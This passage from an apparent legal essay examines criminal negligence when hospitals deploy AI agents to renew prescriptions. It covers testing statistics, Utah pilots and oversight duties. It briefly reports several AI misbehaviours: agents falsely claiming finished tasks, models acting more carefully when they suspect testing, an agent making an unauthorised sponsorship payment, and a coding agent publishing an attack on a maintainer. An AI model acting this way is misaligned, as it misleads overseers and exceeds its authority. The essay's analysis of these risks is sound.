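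### Promises and disclaimers

Suppose the developer's sales brochure promises that the agent "renews prescriptions without supervision", but the instructions require a pharmacist to approve every renewal. The chief pharmacist relies on the brochure, and a patient is poisoned. A similar conflict between marketing and instructions has come up in court cases over Tesla's marketing.

The pharmacist will find it hard to defend herself by pointing to the brochure. A conscientious pharmacist reads the instructions before she hands prescriptions over to the agent, and if they contradict the brochure on such an important point, she has reason to call the developer. Her position is much better if she never saw the restriction because the developer had hidden it in a technical appendix.

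The developer may also be liable. It may rely on customers to be careful only if it has warned them clearly, and it cannot expect them to follow instructions that its own sales staff tell them to ignore. Kızılırmak also ties the developer's duties to its promises. For example, a company that sells a robot for supervising young children has to design it to account for children who climb on shelves. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises its agent for unsupervised prescribing has to make it safe enough for that use.

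If the contract instead says that the developer does not vouch for the accuracy of anything the agent writes, that clause may decide whether the hospital can recover its losses from the developer. But the patient never signed the contract, and the hospital and the developer cannot use it to change what the criminal code forbids.

A contract clause saying that the developer does not guarantee the agent's accuracy may affect the chief pharmacist's defence. Suppliers use such clauses for good and bad software alike, so she learns little from one about how often this agent makes mistakes. But she cannot claim that the developer guaranteed its accuracy. She would need other grounds for trusting it, such as published test results or a trial at her own hospital. A specific exclusion is more serious. If she uses the agent to set doses after the developer has written that nobody should, she can no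 longer rely on the developer's care for this task.

A specific warning also helps the developer. Rosenau discusses a case where young people inhaled an industrial solvent to get high, with fatal results. In his view, the manufacturer was not criminally liable because the solvent was meant only for trained workers and nobody had to foresee such deliberate misuse. A blanket disclaimer gives less protection because it does not identify the danger. The BGH left open whether a stricter label that correctly described the dangers would have made it lawful to continue selling the sprays.

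Kızılırmak reports the argument that people who use a system despite clear warnings have accepted the risk. This argument may count against a deployer who is injured herself, but it does not apply to the patient, who did not accept the risk.

### Responsibility spread over many people

With so many people involved, each can blame somebody else. In *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* (2020), Beck gives the example of a self-driving taxi that fails to detect a white truck in bright sunlight, bounces off it and badly injures a pedestrian. The programmer had not thought of this situation, the authority had examined the car, the owner had only taken delivery of it, and the driver was watching a film because he trusted the car.

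Schünemann feared that companies could organise themselves so that nobody was responsible for anything. Rosenau replies that dividing up the work multiplies responsibility. The worker who makes the mistake may be liable, and so may the superior who chose, instructed or supervised him badly. If the company's organisation is unclear, responsibility depends on who actually did the job. He concludes that it seems someone could be held criminally responsible for any product defect.

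Kızılırmak is much less confident about AI. Developers build on other people's software and pre-trained models, and an error may come from the training data, the code, the hardware or the way they interact. If the system also keeps learning after it is sold, he thinks identifying who was responsible becomes nearly impossible. One of Rosenau's own examples shows a similar difficulty. After a broken wheel caused the 1998 train crash at Eschede, which killed 101 people, a court tried two engineers from the wheel's manufacturer. Despite numerous experts, the court could not establish that the engineers had failed to properly prove the wheel was safe, and eventually discontinued the case.

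Both are right, but about different kinds of carelessness. It may be impossible to find the one person whose mistake put the methotrexate error into the model, but it is much easier to find out who received the hospitals' reports and what they decided. The spray company's directors, for example, met on a known date with a single item on the agenda. Each normally ran his own department, but the BGH held that a recall concerned the whole company, so each had to do everything he reasonably could to bring it about. None could argue that the others would have outvoted him. According to Rosenau, an engineer further down is usually safe from liability once she has fully informed the management, because she cannot order a recall.

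The hospital may also have bought the agent from a company that adapted another developer's model. If both companies were careless, Kızılırmak would excuse neither, even if proper care by just one of them would have saved the patient. The same rule would apply to the chief pharmacist and the developer.

### Systems that depend on people

A developer must also decide how far its agent may depend on the people around it. Kızılırmak would require the developer to plan for human errors common enough to appear in statistics, such as slow reactions, but generally not for deliberate misuse. If a car asks its driver to take over and the driver does not respond, some writers expect the car to turn on its hazard lights and stop. Kızılırmak agrees that the developer should foresee that a driver may not respond, but he does not want this to become an excuse for drivers. In the pharmacy, an agent that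 asks about an unusual dose and gets no answer by closing time should hold the prescription back.

He also gives the example of a pedestrian who is about to cross on red. A human driver may usually count on the pedestrian to wait, but a self-driving car should slow down. Its sensors can follow the pedestrian and the rest of the road at the same time, and a machine that can do this has less need than people do to rely on others.

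This argument also applies to agents that work together. A surgeon who watches the anaesthetist's monitors has less attention for the operation, but a prescribing agent needs only a little computing time to compare every dose with the doctor's original order. Its developer therefore has no good reason to let it assume that another agent has already checked the dose.

Kızılırmak treats reliance between systems as a question of whether one manufacturer may count on another's system to work. He can imagine an adapted principle of reliance for self-driving cars that exchange data with each other. Systems outside such a network would have to be able to handle others' foreseeable mistakes, though not completely atypical ones.

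If a doctor's practice uses an agent to send orders to the hospital, the chief pharmacist may therefore rely on the doctor to have diagnosed the patient carefully, but not to catch an impossible dose, since checking doses is the pharmacy's job. If both agents belong to the hospital, she has no other deployer to rely on and must show that her division of the task between them works.

### Teams of agents that checked less

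There is some evidence that dividing a task can make agents less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on several tasks, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the given data, so the experiment measured how the agents traded safety against cost. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and the researchers typically repeated each set-up about 30 times.

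With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. In a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a deployer cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

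To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it endangered patients, and to try to fix it if they did. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the researchers took these three behaviours into account, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. They call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap less well.

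Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any agent's work, and give all the agents written safety requirements.

The experiment is only a loose match for the pharmacy. Each programmer worked on one part of a program, whereas an agent that approves a renewal can see the whole prescription. The teams also made a worse compromise between two goals, which is different from misreading a dose. But the results undermine the assumption that adding agents increases care.

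### A second agent approves the dose

Suppose the chief pharmacist adds a second agent that must approve every renewal before the machine packs the tablets. It runs on the same model as the first. Her staff test it by inserting wrong doses into old prescriptions, and it catches 90 per cent of them. The first agent makes 3.65 dangerous errors a year on average, so she expects the second to let through about one every three years. The first agent then renews methotrexate as a daily dose, the second approves it, and the patient is poisoned.

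In her calculation, she assumed that the second agent would catch the first agent's errors as often as it caught the ones her staff had invented. But both agents learned from the same data, so if the first treats tablets as meant for daily use unless the record clearly states otherwise, the second probably does too. Neither reads the comments field. The second agent may also see a note from the first that the dose matches the patient's record, and treat this as confirmation.

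Call the share of errors that both agents make *s*, and suppose the second agent misses all of these. If it misses a fraction *m* of the others, it misses *s* + (1 − *s*)*m* of all errors. Here *m* is 0.1, and the results are as follows:

| Share of errors common to both agents | Dangerous errors let through per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| A quarter | 1.2 |
| Half | 2.0 |
| All | 3.7 |

If the agents share half of their errors, the second agent lets through more than five times as many errors as the chief pharmacist expected. Even if it caught all the errors they don't share, it would let through 1.8 a year.

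A second agent built on another developer's model might share fewer errors with the first, but it would make the same mistake if it also could not read the comments field. Giving the second agent the doctor's original order and having it work out the dose before it sees the first agent's answer would help. The chief pharmacist should also test it on errors the first agent has made. The simple dose check, which only compares numbers, would probably have helped her more here than any second agent.

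It is reasonable to expect a pharmacist to recognize that two agents running on the same model are more like one pharmacist reading the prescription twice than like two pharmacists. Pharmacists ask colleagues to check their work because they know that someone who rereads his own work easily repeats his own mistake.

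## Evidence of reliability that could justify reliance

If the chief pharmacist may trust her agent only on good evidence, a court has to decide what counts. According to Schiemann, Schäfer's error-rate test requires extensive and suitable testing but no particular number of tests. The pharmacist could also cite a certificate, the agent's scores on published benchmarks, or its record since she switched it on. Each of these is evidence only about the version of the agent and the kind of work it comes from.

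### Certificates and benchmarks

A certificate shows that somebody other than the seller examined a product for a stated purpose. If an independent body certified version 3 of the agent for renewing blood pressure tablets in adults, the chief pharmacist has good evidence that version 3 is reliable for that task, but much weaker evidence for methotrexate, for children or for version 4.

Some official permissions do not certify that a product is safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets companies try out AI products under temporary exemptions from particular state rules, but it states that accepting a company into this programme does not mean that the state endorses or approves the product. A hospital that treated acceptance as a finding of safety would be mistaken, because the state had made no such finding.

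A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models. The result is usually an average over tasks that someone else chose, and even that average can be unreliable. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only how often an agent succeeds on the first attempt, and too often they base this on a single run. A lead of a few points over a competitor may then be luck.

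More seriously, the benchmark may test a different job from the one the agent will do. Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah, published a study in July 2025 of urgent-care patients seen by video or phone. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99% of cases, but its diagnosis matched in only four out of five. The figures impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, which announced a pilot of automated renewals in January 2026.

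In the first five months, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians who did not approve a renewal had asked for more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of two reviewers considered the renewal appropriate. The two figures are not directly comparable. The earlier study could not have predicted either one, because treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether somebody should stay on a drug. The American College of Physicians points out that a renewal may require reviewing new symptoms, laboratory results and other medicines, and may be when a doctor notices that a patient is getting worse.

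### Why a time horizon is not a standard for reliance

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured in hours of work by a human expert, that the agent is expected to complete with a given probability. The best-known version uses a probability of 50%. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

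That is a remarkable level of ability, but at that point an agent fails as often as it succeeds. METR also publishes an 80% horizon. An agent that got 80% of renewals right would still get 40 of the pharmacy's 200 daily renewals wrong. The 50% point is sensible for comparing models because a few hundred tasks are enough to locate it, but they are far too few to locate the point at which an agent succeeds 9,999 times in 10,000.

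A salesman might argue that an agent with a 27-hour horizon must be nearly perfect at renewals, because each takes a pharmacist only two minutes. If the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its chance of completing a renewal correctly is 0.5^(1/810), since 27 hours contain 810 two-minute periods. It would then make about 9 errors in 10,000 renewals.

The assumption is doubtful, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for the models than tasks that take people 2 minutes. If a renewal is as hard for the agent as half an hour's work, the same calculation gives about 128 errors in 10,000. The horizons are also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026),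 found that plausible systematic errors in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change their rate of growth.

METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so nobody can derive the risk of a methotrexate overdose from them. A chief pharmacist who tried would have chosen the wrong evidence, even if the agent turned out to be excellent.

### Testing the agent on old prescriptions

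She can produce better evidence herself by running the agent, disconnected from the packing machine, on renewals from the hospital's archive. Even if she tests 1,500 of them and finds no serious error, the agent could still make serious errors on other renewals.

Let *p* be the agent's true chance of a serious error in one renewal and *n* the number of independent test renewals. The chance of an error-free test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly ask how large *p* can be before this chance falls to 5%:

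(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This result is called the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 1,500 renewals, the limit is 0.002, or 20 serious errors per 10,000, which is five times the rate of the pharmacists in the earlier example. An agent that made serious errors at that rate would still have a one-in-twenty chance of completing all 1,500 without one. To show that the agent makes fewer than 4 per 10,000, as the pharmacists do, the chief pharmacist needs about 7,500 error-free renewals, roughly what her pharmacy handles in five and a half weeks.

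Even a good agent would often fail this test. An agent that makes only 2 serious errors per 10,000 renewals has a 22% chance of getting through 7,500 without any. She can allow for an occasional error by testing more. If the agent makes one error, the limit is about 4.7/*n*, so she needs about 11,900 renewals to establish the same limit, and with two errors she needs about 15,700. She has to choose the number of renewals in advance, because otherwise she could keep testing until the result looked good.

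The 5% figure is a statistical convention that no criminal court has to adopt. A small test also doesn't prove that an agent is dangerous, since an excellent agent would usually pass it too. But the duty of care depends on what the chief pharmacist had reason to believe when she switched the agent on. If her only evidence was 1,500 clean renewals, she had no good reason to believe that the agent was safer than her staff. Kızılırmak's scheme, which treats an unknown rate of grave errors as an unacceptable risk, would then count against her.

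She may be able to add other hospitals' results to her own. If ten hospitals each test 1,500 renewals and none finds a serious error, the combined limit is 2 per 10,000. The results can be combined only if all ten tested the same version and keep their records in much the same way. A hospital that stores dosing intervals in a separate comments field would learn little about its own risk from the other nine.

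### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three assumes that the test renewals are independent and resemble the real ones. Running 150 prescriptions ten times each does not give 1,500 independent trials, because an agent that misreads a prescription once is likely to misread it again.

Even a properly random sample can fail to reveal a dangerous group of cases. If one renewal in ten is for a drug with an unusual dosing schedule, a sample of 1,500 contains about 150 of them. An error-free result on 150 renewals rules out only error rates above 2%, or 20 per 1,000. The agent from the earlier example, which made 2 errors in every 1,000 of these renewals, would still make no errors on 150 of them about three times out of four. The chief pharmacist can easily fix this by deliberately choosing the difficult drugs, testing far more of them than a random sample would include, and looking at their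 results separately.

Staff also have to check the agent's answers against the archive, which will contain some mistakes by the pharmacists. At 4 serious errors per 10,000 renewals, there will be about three in 7,500. Staff therefore have to examine each disagreement between the agent and the archive instead of assuming that the agent was wrong. This check will miss any mistake that the agent and the pharmacist both made.

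Models that suspect they are being tested may behave more carefully than they do in ordinary use, which weakens the evidence from any test.

### Fifty steps

An ordinary renewal takes the agent a few steps, but clearing a backlog of messages may take 50. If every step succeeds with a probability of 99%, and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with a probability of

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.98% of the time, which allows one failure in 5,000 steps. A developer's success rate for single steps can therefore sound reassuring while the agent fails at two tasks in five.

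Real failures are rarely independent. An agent may correct an earlier mistake, which makes the result better than the multiplication suggests. It may also open the wrong patient's record at step 3 and carry out the remaining 47 steps without further error. The calculation gives a reason to test whole tasks instead of multiplying the results for their parts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends examining every step the agent takes as well as the final result. A test that compared only doses would count a run as a success even if the agent had read the wrong record and reached the right dose by luck.

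### The same task again

An agent can fail at a task it has completed before. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, had agents repeat computer tasks, such as finding something on a website or editing a document. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of the tasks, but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. One successful demonstration is therefore very weak evidence that an agent will succeed at the same task next time.

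Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70% of its runs and in all three runs on 61% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded three times on only about 35% of them. Its failures were therefore concentrated on particular tasks. A deployer can identify the tasks on which an agent is erratic and assign them to people. But testing only easy tasks would make the agent look much more reliable than it is.

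Cosmetic changes to the environment also reduced reliability. When two of the three runs included such changes, the share of tasks on which Sonnet 4.6 always succeeded fell from 61% to 56%, and GPT-5's share fell from 45% to 42%. A pharmacy cannot be sure that its earlier test results still hold after its software supplier rearranges the screens.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also looked for the causes of inconsistency. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness. Removing it made two of three smaller models more consistent and the third less consistent. Rewriting the instructions to state exactly what would count as success helped more reliably. With the rewritten instructions, GPT-5 succeeded in all three attempts on 58% of tasks, up from 45%. The chief pharmacist therefore has to test her instructions as well as the agent. An instruction to "renew if appropriate"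 leaves the agent much more room for interpretation than one to stop whenever the dose or interval differs from the doctor's last order.

Newer models can do more, but their consistency may not improve as much as their average performance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models released over 24 months and found only small improvements in reliability despite large gains in accuracy. They separately measured whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with harmless changes such as a new date format, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do.

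Their measure of consistent outcomes also shows why consistency alone is not enough. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis published in October, found something close to consistent failure among much newer agents. On decisions that it labels "divert", as opposed to "go" and "stop", 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got everything right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks.

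Consistent failures are less dangerous for a deployer than occasional ones because they are easier to find, provided she tests the task where they occur. If the agent turns every weekly dose of methotrexate into a daily one, a single test prescription will reveal the error. If it does so once in 500 times, she needs to test about 1,500 methotrexate prescriptions for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. A court should therefore be much readier to call her careless for missing the consistent error than for missing the occasional one.

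### Track record

Once the agent is in use, the evidence comes from its renewals for real patients. Suppose it completes a year's 73,000 renewals and nobody finds a dangerous error. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous errors is about 0.4 per 10,000, far lower than she could show by any test of reasonable size.

But the count includes only errors that somebody noticed. If staff and patients notice only half of all errors, the limit doubles. They may notice fewer than half, because an overdose in a frail patient may look like the illness getting worse. Asking the agent does not solve this. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers interacted for two weeks with agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed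 it had not. The chief pharmacist needs a record that the agent does not write, such as the packing machine's log checked against a sample of doctors' orders.

Comparing the agent's record with the pharmacists' is also difficult because they may handle different kinds of prescriptions. If the agent handles the simple renewals while staff keep the complicated ones, it should make fewer errors even if it is worse than they are at both. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a car that drives only on safer roads can have a lower death rate than the average human driver without driving any better.

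They also warn of what they call a risk subsidy, in which other safety features hide the risk that automation adds. New cars often come with automatic emergency braking, which prevents crashes whether a person or a computer is driving. In one analysis they cite, early adopters of an automation feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than with it off, yet their cars were still much safer than the average car on American roads. A hospital could wrongly credit its agent with a safety improvement if it installed the agent together with a new program that warns of drug interactions. If errors then fell by a tenth, the warnings may account for the whole improvement, and the agent may have made things slightly worse. The fair comparison is between the agent and pharmacists who have the same warnings.

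### Updates and new conditions

If the developer replaces the model every two weeks, each version's record covers only 2,800 renewals. Even if that record is error-free, it gives an upper limit of almost 11 serious errors per 10,000, well above the pharmacists' 4. The chief pharmacist can add the records of earlier versions only after checking that the new version behaves like them.

She can do this by keeping her archived renewals as a permanent test. Each new version works through the same 7,500 cases before it writes a prescription for a patient. Her staff have already checked the old version's answers, so they only need to read the ones that changed. She should withhold the cases from the developer, whose engineers might otherwise adjust the agent to pass the test without making it better at the job. If she can neither prevent an update nor learn of it in time to test it, she has no basis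 for assuming that last month's results still apply to the agent.

Old evidence can also lose its value even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the hospital runs out of 2.5-milligram methotrexate tablets and buys 10-milligram ones. An agent that writes "four tablets once a week" because every earlier prescription did so will quadruple the dose. Its year without a known error included no renewals with the stronger tablets. Other changes are less visible, such as a laboratory starting to report kidney function in different units. Someone at the hospital has to notice such changes and repeat the tests.

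### Utah's prescribing pilots

A deployer can collect evidence from real patients without relying on the agent from the first day. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how human review loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. The system then issues prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them daily. Accounts differ on whether this second stage covers 500 patients or ends with the 500th. After that, physicians review a sample once a week.

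The limits on the task may protect patients as much as the reviews do. The system can choose only among topical treatments that people have approved in advance, and it does not handle severe acne. According to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the launch.

By the rule of three, 100 patients without serious harm would show only that the rate is below 3%. After 600 patients, the limit would be 0.5%, or 50 per 10,000. That may be enough for a cream from a short list, which at worst usually irritates the skin until the patient stops using it. It would be far from enough for methotrexate, so a hospital could not justify relying on an agent for all its drugs by copying Utah's numbers.

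Utah's pilots for prescription renewals are closer to the pharmacy. In one, a company called Legion renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to review the first 250 requests before prescriptions go out, and they must agree with the system's decisions in more than 98% of cases. Physicians review the next 1,000 decisions afterwards, and the required agreement rises to more than 99%. The company moves to monthly samples only after meeting both thresholds, so it gets more freedom because the system has performed well, not simply because time has passed.

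Agreement is an imperfect measure of safety. With 1,000 requests, the threshold allows nine disagreements, and one about a missing blood test counts the same as one about a potentially fatal combination of drugs. In the Doctronic pilot, the company therefore also rates disagreements by medical risk. Three months in, it had classed all reported cases as "minor-to-moderate" or lower, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The reviewing physicians worked for the company, which is a weakness, but the state has since begun an independent review.

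Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good reason to continue the opening stage, when patients do not yet depend on the system alone, but it does not show that the system will be ready for the next stage.

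The stages also do not give anyone immunity. The state's agreement with Legion leaves all liability in place if a patient is harmed. A German court would probably treat a similar scheme in the chief pharmacist's hospital as evidence of care, but would still ask whether the results justified each step.

### Safety that nobody can measure yet

Schäfer's test compares the agent with people, most importantly on how many patients die. Koopman and Widen argue that nobody can compare death rates in the early years of a technology. Americans drive about 74 million miles for every road death. By the rule of three, a robotaxi company would need about 222 million miles without a death to show that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each. Robotaxis have driven much further since then, but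 each new kind of agent starts without a record.

The pharmacy in the earlier example is in the same position. Its pharmacists' errors cause an estimated 4 deaths per million renewals. To show directly that the agent causes fewer, the hospital would need 750,000 renewals without a death, which would take more than ten years. Less serious errors are more common, so the hospital can gather evidence about them sooner. The chief pharmacist can estimate deaths from these errors, as in that example, but the estimate depends on her assumptions about how often each kind of error kills.

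If nobody could use an agent until its overall safety was certain, nobody would ever find out whether it was safe, because only large-scale use produces the data. Letting deployers go ahead because they expect the technology to save lives eventually would expose today's patients to extra danger for the benefit of later ones, which Koopman and Widen consider ethically controversial.

One proposal is to judge self-driving cars by several criteria at once. Fewer deaths overall is necessary but not sufficient. A car should also meet the industry's safety standards, avoid driving in ways that would be negligent in a human, and not shift danger onto vulnerable groups such as children or pedestrians.

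Their approach suits criminal law well because a person can check most of these criteria before an accident. When the chief pharmacist switches the agent on, she can know whether she tested the dangerous drugs separately, whether the agent ever ignored a doctor's order in those tests, and what would happen if it did so again. A court could not reasonably expect her to have proof that the agent would prevent more deaths than it causes, because no such proof exists at that point.

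### More evidence for graver harm

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out that most of an agent's failures do little damage and a few are catastrophic. An average hides the catastrophic ones, so Rabanser and colleagues leave harm out of their overall reliability score. Otherwise, an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% could score well.

If one kind of error does ten times as much harm as another, it must occur one-tenth as often for the expected harm to be the same. By the rule of three, showing that it is this rare takes ten times as many error-free trials. The acceptable rates in this table are invented, and the last column is calculated from them.

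| Likely result of an error | Highest acceptable rate | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| A late delivery | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| A few days of illness | 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Permanent injury or death | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The pharmacy would need more than four years to handle 300,000 renewals, and no version of the agent will last that long. Aviation has this problem to an even greater degree. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and nobody could first fly the three billion hours needed to confirm it. Engineers instead support such a claim by analysing how each part can fail and building the aircraft so that a single failure does not bring it down.

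The chief pharmacist can do something similar on a small scale. Suppose a simple dose check stops nine in ten of the agent's potentially fatal errors. The agent's own rate of such errors then has to stay below 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, which she can show with 30,000 error-free renewals, or five months of the archive. She must first show that the check stops nine in ten of this agent's potentially fatal errors. If she cannot get this evidence for a drug, she should leave its renewals to the pharmacists.

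Whether an error can be undone matters as much as how bad it is. Doctronic left all injectable drugs off its list for safety reasons, and an injection cannot be undone. If tablets stay in the pharmacy until the next morning, a pharmacist who checks them that evening can still remove a wrong dose. The chief pharmacist can therefore start using the agent for those tablets on modest evidence and collect the rest while it works. For a drug that reaches the patient at once and cannot be withdrawn, she needs the evidence before the first dose.

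## The supervision a deployer still owes

Good test results may justify putting the agent to work, but the chief pharmacist still has to supervise it. If Gless is right that an AI system resembles a subordinate, she must select, instruct and monitor it as she would a newly qualified colleague handling the renewals. Those duties need some adapting, because an agent may need to be told not to answer the hospital's mail or order stock, which a junior pharmacist already knows.

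### Choosing the agent and limiting its task

When selecting an agent, the chief pharmacist has to compare error rates and also ask whether her staff can see what the agent did, stop it mid-task and hold back an update until they have tested it. An agent that makes slightly fewer errors but leaves no usable record may be the worse choice. Kızılırmak observes that precautions with self-driving vehicles work best before the system starts. He gives the example of a driver who injures a child while using a parking assistant with a dirty sensor. The driver could have wiped the sensor beforehand but could do little once the car was moving.

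Instructing an agent means defining its task, and words alone are a weak way to do that. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026), an article on American tort law, describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to seek access but not to buy it. A clearer instruction might have prevented this, but a spending limit that the agent could not change would have been much safer.

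In the pharmacy, the agent needs to read the records of patients whose prescriptions are due and write proposed renewals into a queue. It does not need to send email, alter a doctor's order or control the packing machine. Ordinary software can reject any drug not on an approved list and run the dose check on the rest.

Approval matters most just before a step that is hard to undo. Yao's other example is a coding agent that reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Its operator had let it blog and did not read the post before it went out. He could have let it draft posts freely but kept control of publishing. For the pharmacy, the equivalent step is letting the tablets leave the building.

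### Records and a person who can take over

Nobody can monitor an agent without a record of what it did. Yao would have courts use the interaction log as the main evidence of where an agent departed from its authorised task. For each renewal, the pharmacy's log should contain the agent's version, the data it read, the dose it proposed, the result of the dose check, the name of anyone who approved it, and how long the approval took. The hospital's own software has to write this log, because agents sometimes report work they have not done.

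A missing log may help a defendant, because the prosecution has to prove how the wrong dose reached the patient, and any doubt about that counts in the defendant's favour. But a chief pharmacist who kept no records could not have checked samples either, so the missing log is also a sign that she did not monitor the agent.

Someone must also be able to take over the agent's work. At two minutes each, 200 renewals take 6 hours and 40 minutes, nearly a full working day for one pharmacist. If the hospital has cut that post, switching off the agent will leave patients without their medicines, so staff will hesitate to do it. The chief pharmacist therefore needs a colleague she can call in at short notice, and that colleague has to renew some prescriptions by hand every month to stay in practice.

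### Careless from the start

A deployer can be guilty of negligent undertaking before the agent makes any mistake. Kızılırmak gives the example of driving fast on a motorway, which may be fine for an experienced driver but not for one whose age has slowed his reactions. If the older driver brakes too late, he may be doing his best, but he was at fault for choosing to drive fast.

Kızılırmak applies the rule to drivers who do not know their car's assistance system. If the car warns a driver to take over and he fails to because he does not understand the warning, he may be liable for using the system without knowing how it works. Kızılırmak suggests adding training on such systems to the driving licence.

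The chief pharmacist must know which renewals the agent has handled well, what its typical errors look like, what each alarm means, how to stop the agent, and what happens to half-finished work if she stops it. She doesn't have to understand how a language model arrives at a dose. Nobody fully does, and a rule that required it would prohibit every such agent.

Suppose the agent starts writing wrong doses on a Saturday, and only the computer department, which is closed until Monday, can switch it off. The pharmacist on duty notices the problem and telephones everyone he can think of, but by evening the machine has packed 50 wrong prescriptions. He has done all he could. Whoever let the agent run at weekends, when nobody on duty could stop it, was careless.

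A deployer also cannot defend herself by saying that the agent acted on its own, just as the zoo manager could not blame his tiger. According to Yao, the California statute AB 316 similarly bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomy as a defence in itself.

Kızılırmak expects negligent undertaking to work mainly as a practical ban on amateurs building complex and risky AI systems. He mentions a bot that shopped on the darknet, a hidden part of the internet, in 2014, and concedes that one could excuse its makers because everyone was inexperienced then. That excuse is much weaker for a hospital that deploys an agent today, because the hospital can read about earlier accidents first.

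### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

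Article 26(1), as amended in July 2026, requires a deployer to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the system's instructions for use (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*). Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (original wording, quoted in Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024). A pharmacist lacks authority if they have to ask the hospital's management before stopping the agent, and lacks support if they have to watch the agent while serving patients at the counter.

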